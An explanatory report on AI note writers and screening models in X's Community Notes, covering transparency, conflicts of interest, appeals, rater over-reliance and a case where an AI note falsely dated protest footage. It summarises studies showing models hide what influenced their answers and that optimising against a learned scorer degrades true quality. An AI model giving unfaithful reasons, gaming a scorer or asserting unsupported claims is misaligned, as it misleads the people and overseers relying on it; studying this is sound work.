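| ClaimOpinion | Training code, and a score for any draft a developer submits | The Community Writer's own cut-offs |
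| Notable Post Model | Code for preparing inputs and for training | The log of posts used in training |
| CN Grok, as writer | Full prompt | Weights and training examples |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Full prompt | Weights, training examples and cut-offs |
| The three other rejectors | Full prompts | Rejected drafts and most cut-offs |
| Deletion Model | Code for preparing inputs and for training | Numerical cut-offs |

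X publishes a lot more about its moderation software than most companies do. A competent outsider could build a close copy of the Deletion Model. The two customised versions of Grok are much harder to examine. CN Grok's prompt is brief because its behaviour comes mainly from extra training. The Helpfulness Rejector has the same problem, since its prompt shows what X asks the model but not what the model learned from past notes.

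Deleted notes leave some trace, since DiResta could include them when calculating how often X's notes succeed, but rejected drafts leave none. By DiResta's count, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June 2026. It submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, so it never sent roughly 200,000 drafts to the raters.

To reconstruct those decisions, an auditor would need a log of each draft, its scores, the cut-off at the time and the model version. Releasing the weights would not be enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and X also updates its models. Such logging is already possible on a small scale. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publishes every step taken by an independent AI note writer that covers political claims and usually declines to write a note.

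X would have reasons not to publish everything. If developers knew a rejector's weights and cut-offs, they could tune their drafts to pass it, and some rejected drafts must contain false accusations that the rejectors were right to block. X could still give researchers a delayed sample of rejected drafts with their scores.

### Why a model's reasons may not explain its score

The Helpfulness Rejector is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. X could publish those steps to explain each decision to reject a note. They would be useful, but they might not contain the real cause of the rejection.

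A model's reason for a score can sound sensible and still leave out something that affected the score. If the model gives the score first, the reason can't have produced it. If the reason comes first, the score depends partly on it, but also directly on everything else the model has read. Suppose a model has learned to mark down links to small local newspapers. It might write that the gas-stove note "misses key points" and give it a 2 without mentioning the newspaper, even though the same note with a link to a national newspaper would have received a 4.

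Turpin and colleagues (2023) produced this effect deliberately in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a platform can't assume that they do.

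A more reliable test is to change one feature of a note, such as the newspaper it links to, and see whether the score changes. That requires access to the model itself. X already gives developers access to ClaimOpinion and could give auditors access to the Helpfulness Rejector.

The Deletion Model doesn't have this problem because it is a logistic regression, so its weights show exactly how much each input raised or lowered the probability. Human raters can also misreport their reasons, but anyone can recount their votes without relying on those reasons.

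### Who runs the AI note writers?

Contributors to Community Notes appear under pseudonyms. X's public data mark AI note writers with a separate enrolment code, apiEarnedIn, and the rating form labels their notes as AI-generated. Neither the code nor the label identifies who operates an AI writer's account.

At first, AI notes were a small part of the programme. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), by the American think tank R Street, found that 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18.0% reached Helpful status, more than double the rate for human-written notes. An early analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes displayed each day. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that one of them, "Zesty Walnut Grackle",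 had published 1,143 notes by mid-November.

By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all displayed notes, which Indicator described as power passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Indicator also set up a public page, the *AI Community Notes tracker*, to follow AI's share of displayed notes. In October, DiResta reported that X itself was operating the accounts that wrote most of the published AI notes.

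X disclosed this itself, through the paper by Miller and colleagues, a list of accounts in the released code, and posts by Jay Baxter, the engineering lead for Community Notes. But it did so about 13 months after it admitted the first AI note writer. Until then, even journalists who followed the programme closely and had all the public data could count the accounts' notes but didn't know whose accounts they were.

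Other companies have operated behind pseudonyms. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traced what was then the most active account to Web3 Antivirus, a security company that automatically posts notes about cryptocurrency scams. Its founder said the aim was to help users. That may well be true, but the company also has a commercial interest in warning people about scams, since it sells protection from them. Raters couldn't take this into account because the pseudonym hid who was writing the notes.

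There are good reasons to keep human contributors anonymous. The usual ones are to protect writers from harassment and to make raters judge the note instead of the person (Meta, 2025). A company's software doesn't need protection from harassment. If X published the names of automated accounts' operators somewhere other than on the notes, raters could still judge the notes without seeing those names.

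### X's several roles

The company that runs X also makes Grok, which writes and screens the Community Writer's notes. X decides how AI note writers qualify, which posts they can see and how many notes they can submit, and its own writer competes under those rules.

This creates two conflicts of interest. X could favour its own writer over others, for example by designing a test that suits notes by Grok. It could also shield certain posts from correction. X's owner, Elon Musk, often posts about politics and his own companies, and a screening model that was slightly stricter with corrections to his posts would save him from some embarrassing ones. These conflicts are reasons to check for favouritism, not evidence of misconduct, and no published audit appears to have looked for either kind.

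X replies that the Community Writer has no special privileges. Miller and colleagues state that it runs separately from the company's internal systems, gets its inputs for writing notes only from the public interface, and has to meet the same entry test and quotas as everyone else. Once it submits a note, the same volunteers and algorithm decide whether readers see it. In May, Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X and one of Miller's co-authors, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display showed that people value them.

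Even under the same rules, some participants are better placed than others. DiResta learned this from building an AI note writer for election rumours. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often post explanations on social media instead. People can read these posts but the program can't, though it could read those on X if DiResta paid for access to X's data or to Grok. The program therefore often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has said.

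The Community Writer's models, by contrast, can search X and open posts, profiles, images and videos. Posts on X are among the sources that notes cite most, as DiResta points out, and X's engineers can get them for free. Drafting 240,000 notes in a month, only about 3,600 of which were rated Helpful, would be expensive for an unpaid volunteer. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young, another independent developer, expects to have to raise money to continue the work.

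Even the daily limit of 500 notes per account restricts X less than it seems to. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, an average of more than 1,400 a day, so it must have used at least three accounts. Other developers can run several accounts too, but few could afford to submit 500 notes a day from each.

X's terms may also prevent outsiders from building an equivalent of CN Grok. Miller and colleagues mention that X forbids developers from training or fine-tuning "a foundation or frontier model" on X's content. A small classifier might not count as one, but a customised large language model probably would. Such a model would also need the text of posts as well as the notes, so the rule could protect one of X's main advantages.

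People do have the final say on every note that is displayed, and this is X's best answer to the charge that it decides what readers see. When the Community Writer submits nothing, readers depend on someone else to write the note. People often did so in June, when 30% of the posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal, but this safeguard depends on them continuing to write.

Outsiders could test part of this. A developer with access to the largest feed could record every post in it, use X's list of accounts to find the Community Writer's notes, and compare how often it covered Musk's posts and similar posts by others. This would show any gap, but only X's internal records could show which model caused it.

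### What can authors appeal?

X lets a post's author request "additional review" of a note on the post, and anyone can report a note that breaks the platform's rules. X says its staff can't edit notes. In November 2025 Meta told its Oversight Board that notes could not be appealed, but that it might let post authors request more ratings. Its *Community Notes* page now offers post authors an additional review. If this review works as Meta described, the appeal goes to more volunteers, and a post's author who believes the volunteers are biased can't appeal to anyone else.

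X's help page describes nothing similar for the author of a failed note, who can see the ratings and rewrite the note but can't ask anyone to overrule the result. Some contributors instead use notes to argue about other notes. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025), a comment to the Oversight Board from Germany's Institute for Democracy and Civil Society, reported that 55.5% of a sample of German notes on X did something other than check facts. Many discussed whether other notes were appropriate. The institute attributes this to the lack of a forum on X and Meta, though Meta runs one for active contributors on the chat service Discord.

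Nobody can appeal when a screening model rejects a draft. X's own software wrote the draft, and the readers who might have benefited from seeing the note don't know it existed.

### Does European law require explanations?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) gives users a right to reasons and a right to complain, but only for particular decisions. Under Article 17, a platform must explain why it restricted a user's content, payments or account if it did so because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. It must also say whether it used automated means. Article 20 lets the user complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.

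If X removes a note for harassment, both articles clearly apply, because a note is user content. They probably don't apply when a note stays at Needs More Ratings, because X hasn't said the note breaks any rule, even though it is less visible than its author wanted. They are even less likely to apply to a rejected draft, because X has restricted only its own content.

Adding a note to a post isn't normally a restriction either. Meta says that a post with a note keeps its reach and that its author isn't penalized. But in October 2023 Musk announced that posts on X corrected by a note would no longer earn their authors a share of advertising revenue. If X applies that rule in Europe, an author could argue that the note has restricted a payment, and that X must therefore give them a statement of reasons and a proper complaint procedure. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions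 on complaints, so another vote by volunteers might not be enough.

The Act's duties for very large platforms are a more promising route. These platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and when the European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, the subjects included the effectiveness of Community Notes. Article 40 also lets approved researchers request unpublished data to study such risks, and they could reasonably request a sample of rejected drafts on European elections. This would help them find patterns, but it would not give individual authors an appeal.

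### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content. In November 2025, Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out when expanding notes beyond the United States. Meta asked the Board not to examine the product's general design or how the algorithm works.

The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* points out that X's algorithm measures disagreement along a single dimension, and that Meta had given no sign that its own was different. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics, people on both sides of that dimension can approve a note that offends a minority it doesn't represent. The Board advised extreme caution in such places. It also advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, or initially in those with a history of large disinformation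 networks, which it expects AI to make easier to build and run.

These recommendations are conditional because the Board had little data. Meta gave it confidential general figures, such as the numbers of contributors and published notes. Meta said it planned to release data comparable to X's, including ratings and the history of each note's status, but the Board did not yet have them. The Board therefore couldn't assess how well Meta's notes worked, and called for regular reporting and access for researchers. If even the Board lacked the ratings, outsiders could not recompute a note's status as they can on X. In this respect, X's decisions are much easier to check than Meta's, although there are gaps in what X publishes about its models.

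### Accuracy and legitimacy

*Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2025) argues that accuracy is the wrong main standard for language models that moderate content. Huang distinguishes easy cases, where most people would agree on the answer, from hard ones, where informed people disagree about the rule or how to apply it. A single accuracy figure combines the two, even though a hard case may have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. In hard cases, a platform needs legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have good reason to accept its authority to decide even when they dislike the result. Openness and appeals therefore matter more than they would if accuracy were enough.

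In Huang's framework, easy cases call for accuracy, speed and transparency, while hard cases call for reasons and public participation. Language models can then help by sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, collecting context for human reviewers and making it easier for users to take part.

Few people would mind if a model alone screened a note about a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, which is usually an easy case. A note on whether the council has "banned" gas stoves is harder because people disagree partly about what counts as a ban. Huang's framework would send the gas-stove note to people. A filter that predicts which notes will become Helpful tends to do the opposite, passing the scam note, which raters will approve anyway, and blocking the gas-stove note because it predicts that raters will disagree.

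Huang's proposal has problems of its own. Deciding which cases are hard is itself a use of power, so a model that sorts cases needs checking as much as one that gives verdicts. Explanations that don't reflect the model's real reasons can make a decision look more legitimate than it is. A fair procedure can also fail readers, as it did when raters deadlocked over the Los Angeles vote count. Some readers would surely have preferred a correct note from a source they distrusted to no note at all. But they could at least find out that volunteers had written accurate notes and others had voted them down, which they couldn't have done if a model had discarded the drafts.

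## What happens to human judgement when models screen notes first?

X's models screen draft notes before volunteers choose which ones everyone sees. Although people make the final decision, this arrangement could still weaken their judgement. Raters might rely on a model's assessment instead of forming their own, or lose interest and leave. The programs that write notes might also learn to produce notes that raters like rather than notes that inform readers.

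The evidence for these risks is uneven. Experiments show that people follow wrong machine verdicts, but the participants were not Community Notes raters. Participation figures show that note writers are leaving sooner, but the trend began before AI note writers arrived. The risk that writers learn to write what the screening model scores highly follows from basic statistics, but nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is on X.

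### Following a machine's verdict

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked people to judge true and false political headlines, and showed some participants ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones it was unsure about. Human fact-checks did improve people's judgement.

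In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People with the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both sides reduced this over-reliance, though people still did no better than with a search engine.

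Both experiments used models that made more mistakes than current ones do. A better model gives people fewer wrong verdicts to follow, but it may also give them less reason to check, so they could miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Raters on X see purple text identifying a note as AI-generated, but they don't see a machine's score. They readily reject such notes. R Street found that 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes carried the tag "Note not needed", compared with 42.4% for human-written notes. These figures don't show the label's effect, because nobody has compared ratings of the same note with and without the label.

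The risk would grow if X showed raters a predicted verdict. Copying an accurate prediction would be the easiest way to match a note's final status and so gain rating impact. If raters on both sides did this, the bridging algorithm would count the copied ratings as real agreement. X could measure the copying by showing predictions to a random half of raters and comparing how the two halves rate notes for which the prediction was wrong.

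### Are the volunteers leaving?

In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford report that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, up from 930,000 at the end of 2024. About 605,000 people were active in a typical recent month, and about 40,000 of them wrote notes. The number of active writers has been roughly stable since the second half of 2024.

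This stability depends on newcomers replacing the many writers who leave. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later. The share fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for the second half of that year. Most of this decline happened before X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, so AI writers can't have started it. The programme also depends heavily on a few people, since the top 1% of writers have produced 36% of all Helpful notes since 2024.

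Human writers might leave because most notes are never published, and their chances could fall further if an AI note on the same post is published first. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether publication keeps people writing by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 publication threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold probably differ little in quality, so a difference in what their writers did next would probably be due to publication.

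About 69% of the writers just below the threshold wrote a second note. Publication raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the result is compatible with no effect or a large one. When an accident briefly hid all notes on X in May 2025, the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level, though some of those who kept contributing may not have noticed that the notes were gone.

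People may also stop contributing because they can ask a chatbot instead. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite work by Zhou and Hou, who found that engagement with Community Notes fell when X introduced Grok. According to Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected a trend from the three months before Grok arrived. This method can't easily separate Grok's effect from the effects of other changes at the time.

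Interviews in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) suggest how such a shift might happen. Two users of these communities said that if they couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written an answer, they might as well ask the AI directly. X labels AI notes, which removes that uncertainty, but contributors may still wonder why they should spend an hour on a note that a program can write in minutes.

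R Street found no sign that AI notes were displacing human ones. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, without a clear decline. But AI note writers produced at most 12.7% of each month's notes in that period. By June, X's Community Writer alone was producing 41%, so R Street's data end before the largest change.

For the posts in June that had a Helpful AI note and no human proposal, Miller and colleagues optimistically infer that contributors saw the AI note, found it good enough and chose not to write another. Such posts would be just as common if people had stopped trying to compete with a faster program, or if nobody would have written notes on them anyway. X could distinguish these explanations by withholding the Community Writer from a random sample of posts and counting the human notes that appeared there.

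Raters matter even more than writers when the decision is left to people, and much less is known about why they stay. Miller and colleagues suggest that screening may help keep raters, because they find it satisfying to rate a note that later appears in public. This is plausible, but the paper gives no retention figures. The total number of ratings barely changed as AI notes multiplied. That is evidence against a mass departure of raters, but it also means that each note gets fewer ratings on average.

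### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose a program writes three notes about the gas-stove rule, and an automated rater scores each out of 100. Each score is the note's real usefulness plus some error.

| Draft | Real usefulness | Automated rater's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −6 | 64 |
| B | 62 | +8 | 70 |
| C | 58 | −2 | 56 |

The errors cancel across the three drafts, so the automated rater is right on average. But the program submits draft B, which the rater scored eight points too high, and discards draft A, which is better. The same error inflates the winning score when a simulated jury chooses among many drafts.

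How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how widely usefulness and error vary. If both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, then on average

real share of the lead = variance of usefulness ÷ (variance of usefulness + variance of error)

If the drafts' true quality and the scoring errors both have a standard deviation of six points, half of the top-scoring draft's lead over the average draft is real. The top scorer of three drafts will score about 7.2 points above average and be about 3.6 points better. The top scorer of 100 will score about 21.3 points above average and be about 10.6 points better. In this simple case, choosing from more drafts still improves the note, but the score overstates the improvement by more. X's Community Writer takes up to three drafts from each of its two writing models, so it selects from only a few drafts.

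People who rate the submitted note can correct this kind of error, but they protect against it much less when they make the same mistake as the model, as they might with the gas-stove note that gave the wrong year. Suppose 10% of a program's drafts contain an attractive falsehood like that, and such a draft always gets the highest score. The chance of submitting a falsehood is 10% with one draft, 27% with three (1 − 0.9³), and 65% with ten. In practice, such drafts won't always score highest, so these figures are upper limits, but the chance rises with the number of drafts whenever the scoring favors falsehoods.

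Training a writer on predicted ratings has a similar effect, but it changes all of the writer's future drafts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model, rather than people, as the true judge and trained other models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers for an imitator's score, the true judge's score rose at first, then fell if they optimised far enough. They didn't study notes, but on X the equivalent would be a writer whose predicted ratings kept improving while its notes became less accurate.

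### Let models write, and leave the rating to people

Li and colleagues answer these worries with the division of labour that X now uses, in which models may write notes but only people rate them. Even if a model learns to write notes that an automated rater scores highly, those notes still have to convince people who usually disagree with each other.

They also want models to learn from those people, through what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work as a loop:

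1. Volunteers rate notes, and may explain their ratings in their own words.
2. A second model learns from the ratings to predict how different kinds of people would rate a new note, much like a simulated jury.
3. The writing model drafts a note, and the system turns the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score.
4. Training makes drafts with high expected scores more likely.
5. Volunteers rate the new notes, and their ratings update the second model.

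Human ratings in the last step act as a safeguard. If the second model overrates a particular style, people will reject notes in that style, and the next round of training can correct the mistake. But when X's rejectors block a good draft, volunteers never see it, so their ratings can't reveal the mistake. As a result, the system gets much more feedback on its wrong approvals than on its wrong rejections.

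Besides the risks of persuasive but inaccurate notes and overloaded raters, Li and colleagues concede that people could lose interest in writing notes and that notes could converge on the same inoffensive style. The training loop makes this sameness more likely because, once a model finds one safe formula, nothing rewards it for trying another. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that are unusual in style, framing or research. This would preserve some variety, but unusual notes can be just as inaccurate.

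Li and colleagues would also allow models to help raters. In one proposal, one model argues against a note by looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, another argues for it, and the rater decides after reading both sides. For the gas-stove note, the first model might point out that the council's text gives a different year. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these assistants could make the same errors as the models that write notes. Si and colleagues' experiment suggests that showing raters arguments on both sides would reduce over-reliance on the models, but it doesn't suggest that raters would do better than they would with ordinary search results.

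Other proposals are meant to save raters time. A model could group nearly identical notes and show raters a small, varied selection. It could also find new posts that repeat an old claim and reuse a note that people have already approved, although the match could be wrong in context. Grouping similar notes is a milder form of screening than X's rejectors, because it removes duplicates rather than notes that a model predicts will fail.

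R Street would go further and let models rate notes. Several models, trained to represent different political views, would make initial assessments that carried less weight than human ratings. X would label these ratings and check them regularly for bias. However, giving each machine rating a low weight wouldn't be enough to keep people in charge. If each one counted for a fifth of a human rating, 50 of them would count as much as ten human ratings, the practical minimum for a Helpful note. X would also have to limit the total weight of machine ratings on each note.

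### One AI note writer against human writers

The division of labour works only if people with different viewpoints accept machine-written notes. Li and Bakker tested this in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They compared the 1,614 notes that their AI note writer published from November 2025 to January 2026 with 1,332 human-written notes on the same group of posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

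Their program used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. It declined 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Finished drafts also had to pass a check with ClaimOpinion. The test therefore compared screened machine-written notes with human-written notes that had not been screened this way.

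In the raw results, 18.0% of people's notes were rated Helpful, against 13.1% of the program's. But the program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. The bridging algorithm penalises large scores, and the penalty affects such notes most because they have few ratings to offset it.

Suppose the penalty has the same weight as five ratings, and that a note's ratings on their own would justify a score of 0.45. With *n* ratings, the note gets

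score = 0.45 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 5)

The median machine-written note had 22 ratings and would score 0.37, while the median human-written note had 51 and would score 0.41, just above the threshold. So two equally good notes could have different outcomes because one arrived later. In the real data, the gap disappeared among notes with at least 30 ratings, where 27.9% of the program's notes and 27.0% of the human ones were Helpful.

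When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the average scores slightly favoured the program (0.21 against 0.18). This restriction removes the differences between the two groups of raters but leaves only 13,721 ratings. The difference in the share of Helpful notes was not statistically significant.

Other comparisons suggest that the two kinds of note were nearly equal. When the same person rated a human note and a machine note on one post, they gave both the same grade 71.0% of the time, preferred the machine note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2%. When Li and Bakker used the original scores and gave each post equal weight, the machine note won only 46.4% of the time. The results therefore show that machine notes could compete with human ones, but not that they were clearly better.

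The table shows how each political group rated the notes, with groups based on the raters' viewpoint factors. The figures are averages across notes.

| Raters | Helpful: machine | Helpful: human | Not helpful: machine | Not helpful: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The program's advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters, and it shrank further when the analysis allowed for differences between individual notes and raters. With that adjustment, the program led by about ten points on a 100-point scale among raters in the centre, nine or ten on the left and only one on the right. A note needs support from both sides, so the program's popularity with the left and the centre is of limited use when right-leaning raters still need convincing.

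The rating tags give some evidence on whether such notes please more than they inform. On posts with both program and human notes, raters were less likely to call the program's notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%) and more likely to praise their sources (58.2% against 51.2%). They tagged the two kinds as "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% for the program's notes, 22.6% for the human ones). The program's advantage was thus in tone and sourcing, and ClaimOpinion partly screens for tone.

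This isn't evidence that the notes were misleading. The program cited outlets with better reputations for accuracy, according to Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website that rates news sources. But raters' tags can't establish how accurate the notes were, and Li and Bakker didn't have experts check them. Raters also tagged the program's notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

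### Notes that people and a model write together

In February 2026, X began testing a closer form of cooperation called collaborative notes. When a top writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Automated checks reject drafts that aren't in English, look like spam, are written in an unusual style, or score low on a language model's estimate of their accuracy. After a rejection, the system can try up to ten more times. Contributors rate a draft that passes and suggest changes, and Grok may write a new version.

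De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of AI-generated notes that X had published on 10,600 posts by May 5, 2026. They sorted 10,458 suggestions from participants by type. The most common type, at 40.1%, disputed a claim. Another 21.4% were about whether the post needed a note, and 4.8% objected to the use of AI.

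A model selects which of people's suggestions to use. It adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the editorial suggestions, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the suggestions based on personal values. This is reasonable if the aim is a well-sourced note. But better sources are of little use to a contributor who thinks a joke needs no correction. That contributor can do more by rating the note unhelpful than by suggesting changes.

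The final versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts. The largest gains followed suggestions that disputed the main claim, raised a question about Community Notes policy, or improved the formatting. Gains were smaller after suggestions from highly partisan raters.

Human feedback may not have caused the whole improvement. X replaces a version more readily if people have rated it Not Helpful, and some versions get that rating partly through bad luck with their early raters. Their replacements would tend to score higher even if Grok had changed nothing important. De and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring versions improved most. They suggest that weak notes have more room to improve, but bad luck with early raters would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, X could show a random sample of unchanged notes to new raters and compare their scores with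 those of revised notes.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 9.0% of ordinary human-written notes and 14.1% of ordinary AI notes. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, the share of posts with a Helpful version would be higher, but at most about 3.3%.

The main cause seems to be a lack of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, too few for a note to become Helpful. The median was 12 raters for other AI notes and 23 for human-written notes. Among posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next, using people who rated both to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

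The people who do take part are more experienced and more polarised than other raters. They had rated 936 notes on average, compared with 252 for the raters of other notes. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other proposed note, so most of this work went to posts that might otherwise have had no note.

### What counts as a wasted rating?

R Street found that AI note writers' notes received 304 ratings for every note that became Helpful, compared with 908 for people's notes. It divided the total ratings on each kind of note, including notes that failed, by the number that became Helpful. The figures therefore don't show how many ratings an individual note needs to become Helpful.

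AI notes did three times as well as human-written notes on this measure because they became Helpful about twice as often and received fewer ratings each, about 55 compared with about 81.

The comparison doesn't match notes by post, and it includes some human notes that X would never display. People classified 17.6% of the posts they wrote about as not misleading, while AI note writers can write only on posts they classify as misleading. If those human notes received an average number of ratings and none counted as Helpful, excluding them would reduce the human figure from 908 to about 750, still well over twice the AI figure.

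R Street proposes directing raters to notes by writers with good records, to use ratings more efficiently. It estimates that if people reviewed 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,193 would become Helpful. This assumes that each writer's neglected notes would succeed as often as their notes that already have a verdict, which is probably too optimistic because notes with a verdict tend to be the easy ones.

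Ratings can be useful even when the note fails. If ten people read a false note and reject it, they keep a false correction from appearing under the post. A system that credits only ratings that lead to Helpful notes will undervalue this work.

### The "No Kings" video

On October 18, 2025, the American broadcaster MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest against President Trump in Boston. In a draft note on a post with the video, the AI note writer Zesty Walnut Grackle claimed that the footage showed a protest from 2017. According to Copeland, Ma and Malhotra of BBC Verify, the note had three links about protests in Boston in 2017, but none of them supported that claim.

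The volunteers never approved the note, so it didn't appear under the post for ordinary users. But contributors could see it, and people spread screenshots of it. The fact-checking site Lead Stories reproduced one with the heading "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". The post containing that screenshot called the footage the biggest fraud in American history. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the screenshots were also the basis for a post by Senator Ted Cruz, which later disappeared from his account.

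Grok then told users that the video was from 2017, apparently relying on the same unapproved note. People who asked Grok to check the claim could therefore think they had a second, independent source. PolitiFact confirmed that MSNBC's footage was real by finding the original broadcast and similar views of the protest from four Boston stations and one in New Hampshire. Grok eventually corrected itself, and the AI note writer also posted a correction.

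Human raters did their job on X. Columbia Journalism Review found other AI notes that raters had kept from being displayed, including one about an event in September 2025 that said Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. But raters control only what X displays under a post, so they can't stop someone from copying a draft or another model from treating it as fact. People used the note as evidence despite the warning on the screenshot, perhaps because the note had links and looked like a finished fact-check.

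The case also supports some screening before raters see a note. The Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector, in use by June 2026, would probably have blocked this draft, because pages about protests in 2017 couldn't have contained footage from 2025. Such a check looks for a specific error that anyone can verify, whereas a model that rejects notes because people may not like them could block an accurate correction as easily as a false one.

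Such screening can't remove the risk, because some false drafts will always pass. X could reduce the damage by keeping Grok from using unapproved notes as sources. Screenshots are harder to prevent, because volunteers can't rate a note without seeing it, but they seem to spread false claims only rarely. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, who reported on the case, told Columbia Journalism Review that it was the first time she could remember a false claim spreading through a screenshot of a note that was still being rated.
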